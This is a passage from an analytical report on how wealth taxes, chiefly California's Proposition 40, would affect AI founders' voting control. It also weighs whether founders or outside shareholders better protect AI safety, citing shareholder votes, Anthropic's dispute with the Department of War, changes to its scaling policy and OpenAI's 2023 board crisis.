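The later releases could also cover an annual tax. They free another 5% of his original stake each year, until he can sell all of his new shares after about eight years. With a 5% annual tax and gains taxed at 37.1%, he would have to sell about 49% of his stake over those eight years, and the agreement would free 50%. If he paid at the end of each year and used the freed shares only for the tax, he could make every payment and still have 60.6% of the votes. If he sold ten-vote shares instead, he would lose his majority at the fifth payment.

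By then he would own only about 7% of Meta, so Bebchuk and Kastiel's warning about controllers with small stakes would apply to him more strongly. The plan also depends on finding buyers who will pay nearly as much for a share without a vote. Meta hopes that a large public market in the new shares will keep any discount small.

### Loans, falling prices and charter limits

A founder can also borrow against shares and keep all the votes for the time being. Boll and colleagues found that of Zuckerberg, Page, Brin and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, only Zuckerberg pledged shares in his company as security for loans between 2019 and 2025. He pledged $3.1 billion worth, all in a single year. In estimating Proposition 40's revenue, Boll and colleagues assumed that billionaires would sell assets to pay a third of the tax and use cash or loans for the rest. If Zuckerberg had done that, he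 would have kept just over 60% of the votes. But the one-third share is only an assumption, and Saez advised on the measure's design.

Borrowing becomes risky when the tax comes every year. Suppose a founder borrows to pay a 5% annual tax, and the interest rate equals the growth in the share price. After ten years the founder owes about 40% of what the shares are worth. If the price then halves, the debt rises to 80% of their value. A lender that allows loans of up to half the shares' value would make a margin call, requiring the founder to repay part of the loan or pledge more assets.

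A founder with nothing else to pledge would have to sell 60% of the shares to bring the debt back down to half the value of those remaining, even before paying tax on the sale. A founder who sold shares every year instead would have sold only 40% of them over the same decade. Borrowing can therefore make the loss of votes sudden rather than gradual. Borrowing to pay a 2% tax is much safer, because after ten years the debt would be about 18% of the shares' value, and the price would have to fall by more than 60% before the debt reached half.

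A founder who hasn't borrowed can also be hurt if the share price falls after the tax authority has valued the shares. Proposition 40 would have set each person's bill according to their wealth on December 31, 2026. Taxpayers could have paid over five years, with a 7.5% annual charge on the unpaid balance, but as Walczak points out, they would have owed the full amount even if their company had collapsed in the meantime.

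If the price falls by a fraction *d* before the sale, the founder must sell *t* / ((1 − *g*) × (1 − *d*)) of the holding. A founder must therefore sell twice as many shares if the price halves. In that case, with a one-time 5% tax and gains taxed at 37.1%, Zuckerberg would sell 16% of his stake and keep about 56% of the votes. He would lose his majority to that single tax bill only if Meta's shares fell by about 76%. A founder with 51% of the votes could lose control after a much smaller fall.

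If a company's charter cancels a founder's extra votes when their stake falls below 10%, the founder would lose control sooner than the formula predicts. A founder with ten votes per share has 52.6% of the votes at a 10% stake and about 10% just below it. If Meta had such a rule, Zuckerberg would lose control at the 16th payment of a 2% tax instead of the 20th. If the tax were 5% and his gains from selling shares were also taxed, he would lose control at the fourth payment instead of the fifth.

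### How owners pay in countries with a wealth tax

Business owners in Europe have paid wealth taxes for decades, and some seem to get the money from company dividends. A study described by IESE, a Spanish business school, found that when majority shareholders faced a sharp rise in wealth tax, closely held companies, and family firms in particular, became more likely to raise their dividends. The study used public data on 4,381 companies in European countries that had a wealth tax at some time between 2000 and 2017, according to Wealth Professional's *Taxes shown to ramp up dividend payouts*. The finding suggests that owners who can take cash out of a company often do that before selling control, although some may have sold shares as well.

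In Norway, companies whose owners pay the wealth tax also tend to grow more slowly. BI Norwegian Business School warns that a simple comparison does not show that the tax is the cause. Those owners may have larger and more mature companies, which would pay more dividends and grow more slowly anyway.

Norway's wealth tax is also easier for owners to pay than a tax on AI founders would be. Norway usually values private companies for the tax at less than their market value, often at book value, which leaves out most of what a company's knowledge and reputation are worth. An AI lab's book value may be a small fraction of what investors would pay for the lab. A founder taxed on the investors' valuation would owe far more than a Norwegian owner of a similar company.

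Dividends would not help most AI founders much in paying the tax. To cover a 2% wealth tax after paying 37.1% on the dividend, a founder needs the company to pay out about 3.2% of its value each year, whatever the size of the founder's stake. Investors value Alphabet at about 35 times its annual profit, so even if it paid out everything it earned, the dividend would be only 2.9% of its value. Boll and colleagues calculate that between 2019 and 2025, Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang received only 3.7% of their share of profits at Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia as dividends.

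At its 2025 valuation, Mistral would have had to pay about €234 million a year in dividends for each founder to receive the €19 million needed for the tax. It wasn't making a profit, and its three founders, with 8% each, might not have had the votes to insist on a dividend. The European owners who raised dividends had majorities, and many ran established family businesses.

AI founders would therefore have to rely more on sales and loans, and the richest of them have so far sold very little. Between 2019 and 2025, Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang together realised $11.8 billion in capital gains and gave $17.4 billion of stock to foundations and charitable funds. Their combined wealth was $882 billion at the end of 2025, so a 2% tax would be almost $18 billion in one year.

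## California's attempt to count voting power as wealth

The estimates of how long founders could keep their majorities mostly assume that a wealth tax falls on the market value of their shares. Proposition 40, the one-time 5% tax that California voters rejected in November 2026, would have used founders' voting power to estimate how much of a company they owned, which could have produced much larger tax bills for some of them.

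### The clause and its purpose

Under a clause in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, the percentage of a business that a taxpayer owned "shall be presumed to be not less than" the taxpayer's percentage of the votes or other direct control rights. A founder with a tenth of the shares and half the votes would therefore be presumed, for tax purposes, to own at least half the company.

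Winuk (2025) submitted the first version of the measure for its proponents on October 21, in *Request for Circulating Title and Summary*. That version already contained the clause, and the November amendment, *The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act*, left it unchanged. Mike Solana was therefore wrong when he wrote in Pirate Wires that the drafters had "quietly amended" their proposal in late November 2025 to include the clause, and Tan repeated the error.

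The drafters mostly said publicly what the voting clause would not do, but its place in the text suggests why they wanted it. It belongs to the rules for businesses without a market price, where the state relies on owners to report their own percentage. Someone who controls a private company can influence who gets which class of shares and when the company pays dividends, so they may be able to make their official stake look small. A neighbouring rule presumed that people with a right to future profits owned the largest percentage they might earn. Another disregarded any feature added to an asset largely to lower its appraised value. The voting clause seems to guard against understated stakes in a similar way, by having the state presume the higher figure unless the owner proves a lower one.

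In Stanford Law School's *The Politics and Promise of a Billionaire Tax*, Darien Shanske, one of the drafters, gave a broader reason for taxing unsold shares. He said a lawyer who earns $10 million from a successful stock market listing pays California about 13% tax on most of it, while a founder who becomes a billionaire through the same listing pays no income tax until they sell.

### Two bills for the same shares

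In January, Fortune (2026) reported Garry Tan's example of a founder with 3% of a company's value and 30% of its votes. Tan was referring to Larry Page and Sergey Brin, each of whom, he wrote, owned about 3% of Alphabet, then worth about $4 trillion. A 3% stake would be worth about $120 billion at market price, and a 5% tax on it would be about $6 billion. If the state treated the founder as owning 30% of Alphabet, it would tax about $1.2 trillion, and the bill would be about $60 billion, half the value of the founder's actual stake.

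The table includes the 37.1% tax on gains from selling shares. It assumes that every share the founder owns carries ten votes and drops to one vote when sold.

| | Drafters' reading | Critics' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed share of the company | 3% | 30% |
| Value that the state taxes | $120 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| Wealth tax | $6 billion | $60 billion |
| Part of the holding the founder must sell | 8% | 79% |
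| Founder's votes afterwards | 28% | 8% |

Tan's figures exaggerate the effect on Brin and Page. According to Walczak, Brin owned 5.8% of Alphabet and held 25.2% of the votes, while Page owned 5.4% and held 27.1%. On the critics' reading, Brin would have owed about $51 billion and Page about $54 billion, between a fifth and a quarter of their holdings. Both reportedly left California before the residency date, and if so, they would have owed nothing.

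Tan also assumed that a founder whose shares carry ten votes each has a percentage of the votes ten times their percentage of the shares. He wrote that such a founder with 10% of a $10 billion company would count as owning all of it and owe $500 million. But if everyone else's shares carry one vote each, the founder has only 52.6% of the votes and owes about $263 million. That is still more than five times the $50 million due on a 10% stake.

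Tony Xu, a co-founder of the delivery company DoorDash, had the most extreme result in Walczak's calculations. He owned 2.6% of the company and had 57.6% of the votes, so he would have owed $2.62 billion on shares worth $2.41 billion. Walczak thought Xu would almost certainly persuade the state to drop this valuation. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had 3.8% of both the shares and the votes, so the clause would not have affected him. *The architects of California’s wealth tax idea want to clarify some things* (Sosa, 2026) reports that Huang was "perfectly fine" with the tax and that Walczak thought his lack of extra votes might be the reason.

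According to the valuation firm Stout, the clause put a founder's presumed percentage into a default formula that valued a business at its book value plus 7.5 times its average annual profit over three years. Tan and Walczak both multiplied the founder's votes by the company's market value instead. Alphabet earned $132 billion in 2025, according to McLean, so the profit part of the formula would come to no more than about $1 trillion. Adding several hundred billion dollars of book value would still leave the total far below Alphabet's $4 trillion market value. Under the formula, a founder with 30% of the votes would owe roughly $20 billion.

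Another rule could have restored the $60 billion. The state could not value a business below the price in any funding round or "other sale of equity" within two years of the valuation date, unless the taxpayer proved that this price was much too high. It is unclear whether ordinary stock exchange trades would have counted as such sales. The rule applies more clearly to private AI labs and matters more for them, because they raise money at enormous valuations but may have no profits and little book value.

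### Whether a ten-vote share is publicly traded

The drafters replied that the measure would not tax founders of listed companies on their voting power. In a memo, the law professors Brian Galle, David Gamage and Darien Shanske and the economist Emmanuel Saez called the critics' interpretation a misreading. The memo's abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Expert Report on Valuation of Controlling Shares of Publicly Traded Companies*. The three law professors also promised in an open letter to "California billionaires" that nobody would pay tax on more than "the actual market value of their holdings", Sosa reports. A separate rule in the measure valued publicly traded assets at their trading price on December 31, 2026, and the voting clause applied only to business interests outside that rule.

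In *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, Walczak, a senior fellow at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposed the measure, disputed how much the market-price rule covered. He pointed out that the rule concerned publicly traded assets, not publicly traded companies. Nobody can buy one of Mark Zuckerberg's ten-vote Meta shares on an exchange, because a share loses its extra votes when he sells it. On this view, the voting clause applies to those shares even though Meta is publicly traded.

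Each side could find support in the measure's definition of a publicly traded asset. The definition covered assets that trade on an exchange, which favoured Walczak. It also covered any asset whose value the Franchise Tax Board, California's tax authority, considered "readily ascertainable through similar means". If a founder can exchange a ten-vote share for a listed share at any time, the ten-vote share's value is easy to find. Walczak accepted that the board might reason this way and hoped it would.

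Stout thought the drafters' interpretation was "far from clear" from the wording, but found a strong case for using the market price when founders' shares have the same economic rights as the listed shares, convert freely into them, and must convert when transferred. The law firm Hanson Bridgett concluded that either valuation was possible. The drafters probably had the better argument about companies such as Meta, since there is little reason to base a tax on fair market value on a price that no buyer would pay.

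By April 2026 the two sides no longer disagreed about intent. Walczak told Sosa he believed the drafters had not meant to tax listed shares by voting power, but he worried that the state might overtax about 80 billionaires anyway. Galle expected a judge in any dispute to rely on the drafters' public statements, and said "That last word will be our word." He may have been too confident, because California courts generally interpret a ballot measure by its wording and by what voters would have understood, and give less weight to its drafters' private intentions. The Franchise Tax Board declined to comment.

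The measure was defeated before the board issued rules on the clause or a court interpreted it, so the dispute was left unresolved. A future wealth tax could avoid the problem with one sentence valuing every convertible founder share at the listed share's price.

Founders of private companies had more reason to worry, because the clause plainly applied to them. If Mira Murati of Thinking Machines had owed the tax, the state could have started by presuming that she owned most of the company, because she reportedly controls most of its votes. The same presumption would apply to Ilya Sutskever if he has a majority of the votes at Safe Superintelligence. The mission-driven labs most exposed to a founder's sale of shares were therefore also the most likely to have the founder's stake overvalued.

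### Proving a lower value

Founders could rebut the presumption with a certified appraisal, but they needed "clear and convincing evidence" that the presumption would substantially overstate the actual value of what they owned. Stout gives the example of an owner with 55% of the votes who would receive only 10% of any dividends or sale proceeds. The company's charter would be good evidence that this owner's economic stake was 10%.

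Walczak doubted that appraisals would reliably protect founders. A court might hesitate to reject a method that the measure prescribed. An appraiser would also have to decide how much to add for control without a market for it. Stout noted that the measure did not define "actual value", although it presumably meant fair market value.

The measure set penalties of 20% or 40% of the unpaid tax for taxpayers who substantially undervalued their assets, and up to 4% for their appraisers. In Walczak's example, an appraiser values a private business at $5 billion, but the board decides it is worth $6 billion. The owner could owe a $10 million penalty and the appraiser $1 million.

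The possible penalty was much larger for an appraiser valuing a founder's super-voting shares. Walczak's figures imply a tax of about $11 billion on Zuckerberg's Meta stake at market price and $48 billion on the critics' reading. If the board had insisted on the higher valuation, an appraiser who had certified the lower one could in theory have faced a penalty of $1.5 billion. The board could have chosen not to impose it, but Stout reported early signs that some national firms would refuse the work. The Tax Foundation argued in August 2026 that such uncapped penalties might violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

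### The deferral account

Proposition 40 would also have let some founders postpone the tax through a deferral account, a contract with the state under which they paid only as they took money out of their company. It was open to people whose tax bill exceeded the total value of their publicly traded assets, and they could defer only the excess.

Suppose a founder owned $2 billion of shares in a private AI lab and no listed investments. The ordinary tax would be $100 million. With a deferral account, the founder would owe nothing at first and keep every share and vote. If the founder later sold $40 million of shares, the state would collect 5% of that, or $2 million. If the company then failed, the state would get nothing more. If the stake instead grew to $10 billion and the founder sold it all, the state would collect $500 million.

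Dividends would also count as withdrawals, while ordinary transactions that maintained or increased the company's value would not. The founder would have to file a report every year, even after leaving California. When the founder died, the estate would have to settle the account. Heirs might then face some of the pressure that newspaper families felt under the estate tax, though the tax rate would be much lower.

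The drafters called fears of forced sales "absurd" in their open letter. They cited a Forbes estimate that 72% of Californian billionaires' wealth was in publicly traded stock, which is easy to sell or borrow against. They also argued that the tax would reduce a billionaire's stake only slightly, and only if they chose to pay by selling shares. Zuckerberg could sell 5% of his stake and still own 13% of Meta. These points do not help a founder whose only asset is a valuable private company, but the deferral account was a good answer to the control objection in that case. It would have left the shares with the founder, unlike Ro Khanna's later suggestion of exchanging them for a loan from the state.

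Walczak pointed out that the account excluded some people who needed it. A founder who owed $100 million and held $110 million of listed shares that had cost almost nothing would not qualify, but selling all the listed shares would leave only about $69 million after tax on the gains. The founder could still pay in instalments, but the charges would raise the effective rate from 5% to 5.75%.

He also objected that the state would become a co-investor in the founder's company. It would share in growth long after the founder had left California, and could impose restrictive terms in the contract. But it would also share in losses, which would protect founders from owing tax on wealth that no longer existed, the danger Palmer Luckey had described.

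Founders' access to the deferral account depended partly on how the dispute over voting shares was resolved. If ten-vote shares were publicly traded assets, as the drafters maintained, their owners would be taxed on the market price but could seldom defer the tax. More founders could defer if the shares were not publicly traded, but they would owe more. Walczak thought their deferred tax would still reflect their votes. Judging by the text, the tax appears lower for a founder who sells shares for cash, because it was 5% of the value withdrawn. A founder who closed the account but kept the shares would have had to value them under the ordinary rules, which included the voting clause.

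### Anthropic's Class F share

The Class F share carries 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote and no economic rights, so it separates votes from value more completely than a ten-vote share does. The closest published comparison is in *California's New Wealth Tax Proposal*, by the tax lawyers Noonan, Chase and Kelly (2026). They imagine a father who puts money into his daughter's flower delivery business and receives only shares that he can't sell, with half the votes. When the company goes public at a value of $5 billion, the clause presumes that he owns $2.5 billion of it. He owes $125 million, although the company has never paid him anything.

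Noonan and colleagues don't discuss how the father could have avoided this bill. He has no listed investments, so he could have opened a deferral account and paid nothing until he received money from the shares. An appraiser could also have argued that the shares were worth little because they would never pay him anything.

Anthropic's founders would have found it harder than Zuckerberg to rely on the drafters' interpretation. Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares convert into listed shares when he sells them, so the listed price is a natural way to value them. The Class F share has no claim on profits, so no listed share is equivalent to it. It would probably have fallen outside the market-price rule, and the voting clause would then have applied.

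At the closing price on November 20, 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. If the state had treated the Class F share as 50.1% of that, the tax on it would have been about $38 billion, or $5.4 billion for each of the seven founders in the company that holds it. Each would have owed about $1.1 billion more on ordinary shares worth $21 billion. They could not have used deferral accounts, because their listed shares were worth more than the tax. Their promise to give away 80% of their wealth would have reduced the tax only if it was legally enforceable and they had made it by October 15, 2025.

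Even under this hostile interpretation, the founders would have kept control of the general vote. Each would have had to sell almost half of their ordinary shares to pay this bill and the tax on their gains, but each needs to keep only about 2% of their holding to have a say over the Class F share.

The founders could also have contested it in several ways. They own interests in the Founder LLC, which presumably has few assets and no profits, so the default formula might have valued those interests at close to zero. The clause referred to a taxpayer's percentage of "overall" voting rights, and the founders have no vote in electing four of Anthropic's seven directors. An appraiser could also have shown that the Class F share entitles its holder to none of the company's value. But a rival might pay billions of dollars for the share if its votes transferred to the buyer.

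### Control as a taxable asset

Even a clearer clause would have left open whether a wealth tax should count control at all. Buyers who want to run a company usually pay more than the market price for a controlling stake. In 2024, as OpenAI planned to restructure, the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the company's nonprofit should be compensated for giving up control, in addition to the value of its shares. The group put the usual premium for control at 20% to 30% of a company's value. For OpenAI, which investors then valued at $150 billion, that would be $30 billion to $45 billion.

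Fortune (2026) reports that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit's 26% stake in the restructured company was fair value for what it gave up. If control is worth billions when a charity gives it up, a founder can't easily claim that it is worth nothing. Founders also benefit from control without selling it, because it gives them a secure job and the power to direct the company. Homeowners similarly pay property tax on houses they don't intend to sell.

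But many founders can't sell their extra votes the way homeowners can sell their houses. A lawyer who examined Alphabet's charter for Fortune (2019) found that Page's and Brin's super-voting shares become ordinary shares when they die, so their heirs can't inherit the extra votes. A buyer would pay only the ordinary price for such a share. A founder might still make money from control if the company offered extra stock in exchange for the votes. The state could tax that stock when the founder received it, without having to guess its value beforehand.

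As the critics read it, the voting clause would also have overstated the price of control. Noonan and colleagues calculated that it could add about $730 billion, or 47% of Meta's value, to Zuckerberg's taxable wealth. Public Citizen described a much smaller premium, 20% to 30%, which buyers pay for control they can actually acquire.

Someone who considers founder control dangerous might defend the clause as a tax on keeping that control. The state would have measured wealth on December 31, eight weeks after the election. Zuckerberg could have converted his ten-vote shares into ordinary shares before then, which on the critics' reading would have saved him about $37 billion. Converting would have ended his voting majority without his selling any shares, and the state's method of valuing his stake would have given him the reason to do it.

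Taxing voting power as wealth would be a crude way to reduce dangerous concentrations of power. Founders rich enough to pay the tax could keep their votes, as Anthropic's founders probably could have. A founder would also owe the same amount whether they used those votes to delay a dangerous model or to release it early.

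## Whether founders or outside shareholders protect safety better

The control objection and the reply to it both depend on a guess about whether new owners would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Nobody has measured the difference, but there is some evidence from shareholder votes on AI proposals, held every year since 2024, and from several hard decisions the labs have made in public.

### Who would buy the shares

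When the founder of a listed company sells shares on a stock exchange, institutions buy most of them. Index funds would buy a good part automatically, because they hold every company in an index in proportion to its weight, and the main American indexes count only the shares that the public can trade. A founder's sale adds to that number, so the funds buy some of the shares without judging the company. Their stakes are large but much smaller than a founder's. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside holder at Alphabet, had 2.5% of the votes in April 2026, while Larry Page and Sergey Brin had 52.7%, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).

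Shares in private labs go mostly to venture funds, technology companies and sovereign wealth funds, which invest government money. Some sovereign funds look nothing like the hostile state that people who raise the objection warn about. Norway's, the largest in the world, backed a June 2026 proposal that Alphabet report on the risks of government use of its cloud and AI services (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). Alphabet's management opposed the proposal.

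Funds owned by autocracies are a more serious worry, but Anthropic sold shares to Qatar's sovereign fund in 2025 without a wealth tax forcing it to. Dario Amodei had told staff that summer, in a message that Wired obtained, that he disliked the prospect of enriching dictators but thought it would be hard to run a business on a rule against ever doing so.

The cloud companies are the rivals most likely to buy shares. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes. Under Google's latest purchase agreement, if the purchase would have taken Google past an agreed ownership level, Google would have received fewer shares and lent Anthropic the rest of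 the money.

Several other rules would keep a feared buyer from gaining control, though few would keep it from owning shares. Private companies usually reserve the right to refuse a share transfer, or to match an outsider's offer and buy the shares themselves. In the United States, a company must notify the antitrust agencies before it buys a large block of another company's voting shares, and the agencies can sue to stop a purchase that would reduce competition.

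Foreign buyers face a separate review. CFIUS, an American government committee, can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American company. If the company makes critical technology, CFIUS can also review a small stake that brings a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions. It generally can't review a small passive stake. France, which counts AI as a sensitive technology, reviews investors from outside the European Economic Area when they pass 25% of the votes in a sensitive company, or 10% if the company is listed.

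Share sales to pay a tax would take a very long time to reach such levels. Suppose each of Mistral's three founders had 8% of the company, and one foreign investor bought everything they sold to pay a 2% annual tax. The investor would gain about half a percent of Mistral a year. It could get a much larger stake much sooner by leading the next funding round.

### How outside shareholders have voted on AI

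Shareholders at American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most AI proposals ask the directors for a report, and the directors can legally refuse even if a majority votes in favour. The votes still show what investors are willing to ask for.

The founders' ten-vote shares hide much of this at Alphabet and Meta, because neither company publishes results by share class. Analysts estimate the outside vote by assuming that insiders cast all their ten-vote shares as the board recommended, and subtracting those votes from the published totals. If insiders did not vote some of those shares, or used them to support a proposal, outside support was lower than the estimate.

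The 2024 estimates in the table come from *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) by Open MIC, an advocacy group that filed that year's proposals on misinformation. PRI, the investor network, gives the corresponding totals in *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation at Meta* and *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*. The 2026 Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, which subtracts all the ten-vote shares, including the few that Page and Brin don't own. The 2026 Meta figures come from *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's recalculation without Mark Zuckerberg's votes.

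| Meeting | What the proposal asked for | Support, all votes | Support without insiders' votes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 16.7% | 56.3% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 17.6% | 45.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on the data used to train AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
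| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on the handling of user and cloud customer data | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal duty for the audit committee to oversee AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |

Only one proposal in the table, at Meta in 2024, won a majority of the outside vote, so Zuckerberg seems to have blocked a report that most other shareholders wanted. The other seven would have failed even without the founders' votes. In 2025 the proposals on training data drew 9.9% at Meta, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta*, and 12.3% at Alphabet, almost the same totals as in 2026.

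Norway's fund supported the proposal on user and cloud customer data. More than 40 investors managing $1.15 trillion had campaigned for it, but Nolan reports that they held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet stock, which is around 0.05% of the company. Alphabet's other outside shareholders mostly declined to join them.

Microsoft and Amazon are useful test cases for whether outside shareholders protect safety, because each of their shares has one vote and no founder comes close to a majority. In December 2024, a proposal at Microsoft on the data used to train AI got 36.2% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*. A year later, a very similar proposal got 13.4%, according to Microsoft's published results. Two other proposals at that meeting got more support but did not pass. One, for a report on data centres in Saudi Arabia and other countries with similar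 human rights records, where a government might use the technology for surveillance or repression, got more than 27%. The other, on whether Microsoft's checks prevent customers from misusing its products, got more than 26%, GeekWire reports.

The most popular AI shareholder proposal at Amazon in 2026, on how data centres affect the company's emissions targets, got 18.4% of the vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Similar proposals got about 7% at Alphabet and Meta. A proposal at Amazon for a council of workers to advise on AI got almost no votes.

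Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta has also fallen, from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis, which advises institutions on how to vote. Proposals on how boards should oversee AI got much less support in 2026 than other governance proposals at these companies. Glass Lewis takes this as a sign that investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's fund, gave a similar reason for the fund's vote against a proposal at Microsoft on the use of AI in oil and gas production. It said the fund does not support such proposals when a company has no significant gaps in how it manages or reports the risk.

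Politics may explain part of the decline in average support. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have pulled back from environmental and social proposals amid a backlash against that kind of investing, according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026).

Outside shareholders are far more eager to increase their own power than to support social and environmental proposals. In 2026 an estimated 85% of them at Meta and 96% at Alphabet voted to give every share one vote. Most of the outside vote at Alphabet also opposed the executives' pay. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that governance proposals at technology companies averaged 37% support, while social and environmental ones averaged 13%.

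These votes are indirect evidence about catastrophic risk, because the proposals dealt with misinformation, privacy, copyright and electricity, and none asked a company to delay or withhold a dangerous model. A conservative advocacy group filed the proposal on training data, which may have put off some investors who would like more oversight of AI. A company can also respond before the vote. Alphabet set up a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, and its board then cited the committee as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. Still, the voting record offers little evidence that outside shareholders would restrain a reckless lab.

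### Investors who own the whole market

According to one theory, index funds have a reason to be more careful than founders, because a fund that owns shares in every listed company loses money when one company harms the others. Writers on corporate governance call such an investor a universal owner.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of every company. A lab can gain $100 billion by releasing a model early, but the release creates a 1% chance of a cyberattack that would destroy a fifth of the value of all other companies, which are together worth $60 trillion. The expected damage is 1% of $12 trillion, or $120 billion. The fund gains $5 billion from the release and expects to lose $6 billion, so it should want the lab to wait. A founder who owns 1.4% of the lab and nothing else gains $1.4 billion. Even if the attack would also bankrupt the lab, and the lab is worth $1.5 trillion, the founder's expected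 loss is only about $0.2 billion.

In general, if *G* is the lab's gain, *q* the probability of disaster, *h* the fraction of value that other companies would lose and *M* what those companies are worth, the release is bad for the fund whenever

*q* × *h* × *M* > *G*.

The size of the fund's stake cancels out if the fund holds the same fraction of every company. By this reasoning, a tax that moved votes from founders to index funds would give those votes to investors with a financial interest in caution.

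In practice the fund's managers have very little reason to act on it. If they persuaded the lab to wait, shareholders would together be $20 billion better off, and the fund's clients would get $1 billion of that. An index fund that charges 0.05% a year would collect an extra $500,000. To earn that, it would need staff who can judge whether a frontier model is safe and argue with the people who built it. Competing funds would get the same benefit without paying for such staff, and investors choose index funds largely because they are cheap.

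Competition between labs weakens the theory further. If one lab waits and a rival releases an equally dangerous model, the danger remains and the fund has only lost money. The fund could press every lab to wait, but OpenAI and the Chinese labs are mostly outside its reach. Pressing several companies at once is also legally risky. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in coal companies to reduce the supply of coal.

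A universal owner has a financial reason to prevent only harm that lowers the value of companies. Mass surveillance might not lower it, and AI that replaced most workers might raise it. The theory is sounder for extreme disasters, since companies lose their value if their customers die. But a founder would die in the same disaster and so also has a reason to prevent it, which means ownership makes less difference there than it does for a costly cyberattack.

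### Anthropic and the Department of War

The best evidence that founders are good stewards of safety comes from a dispute over military use of Claude. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without a human decision, even though it risked losing a contract worth up to $200 million.

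In early 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued, and on August 27 a federal court in northern California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

Nolan reports that OpenAI and Google, by contrast, made deals with the Pentagon that raised concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI defended its deal by pointing to limits in the contract, but Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of its robotics team, resigned over the deal in March.

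Anthropic's founders gave up money and confronted the Pentagon, which is roughly what the control objection predicts careful founders will do. But they did so months before the Class F share gave them 50.1% of the general vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei sat on the board, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to elect its majority, and each founder owned only a small part of the company, so the founders relied on their authority as executives. Google, where two founders could outvote all the other shareholders, signed with the Pentagon.

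### Commitments that founders loosened

Anthropic's leaders also relaxed one of their own promises in February 2026. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures Anthropic will take as its models become more capable. Since 2023, the policy had committed the company to pause if it could not make a model safe enough in time. The third version dropped this commitment to pause even if rivals carried on. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

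The pressure came from competitors and from the lack of regulation that would bind them all. Shareholders did not vote on the change, and there is no public sign that they demanded it.

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessments and its plans for a model are adequate (Sharma 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). The first two officers were co-founders, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses much of the same risk. This is a real check on the argument that a lab in a race will be most tempted to use.

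Whether the change was reckless depends on whether a lone pause would have helped. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company won't slow down on its own, beyond steps such as letting outside evaluators work inside it. He also reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which the company says it must do to avoid losing to its rivals. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure", he said, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Keeping that promise in every case would probably require Anthropic to stop alone at times.

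Google's founders had firmer control when their company changed its position. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. Nolan recounts that in 2025 it replaced the pledge with a general commitment to develop AI responsibly and within the law. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he had reportedly obtained a promise that its technology would not be put to military use.

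Page and Brin could have preserved the pledge but did not, though they may have taken no part in the decision. They sit with the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on the board's executive committee, which did not meet in 2025. Human rights groups and some employees criticised the change, and employees in London have since begun organising a union over a deal with the Pentagon. Some investors wanted stronger safeguards because of it, but the vote in June 2026 showed that they were few.

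Elon Musk's xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation by May 2024. Musk controlled the company and said nothing about the change at the time, so outsiders don't know whether investors had asked for it. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round that month, while Musk was suing OpenAI for departing from its founding mission.

### The directors who dismissed Altman

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is the only case in which people without a financial stake tried to overrule a founder. The nonprofit board, which had full legal control, dismissed Sam Altman and said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote on who ran the business, but they got Altman back within days because almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many of those employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued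 OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt.

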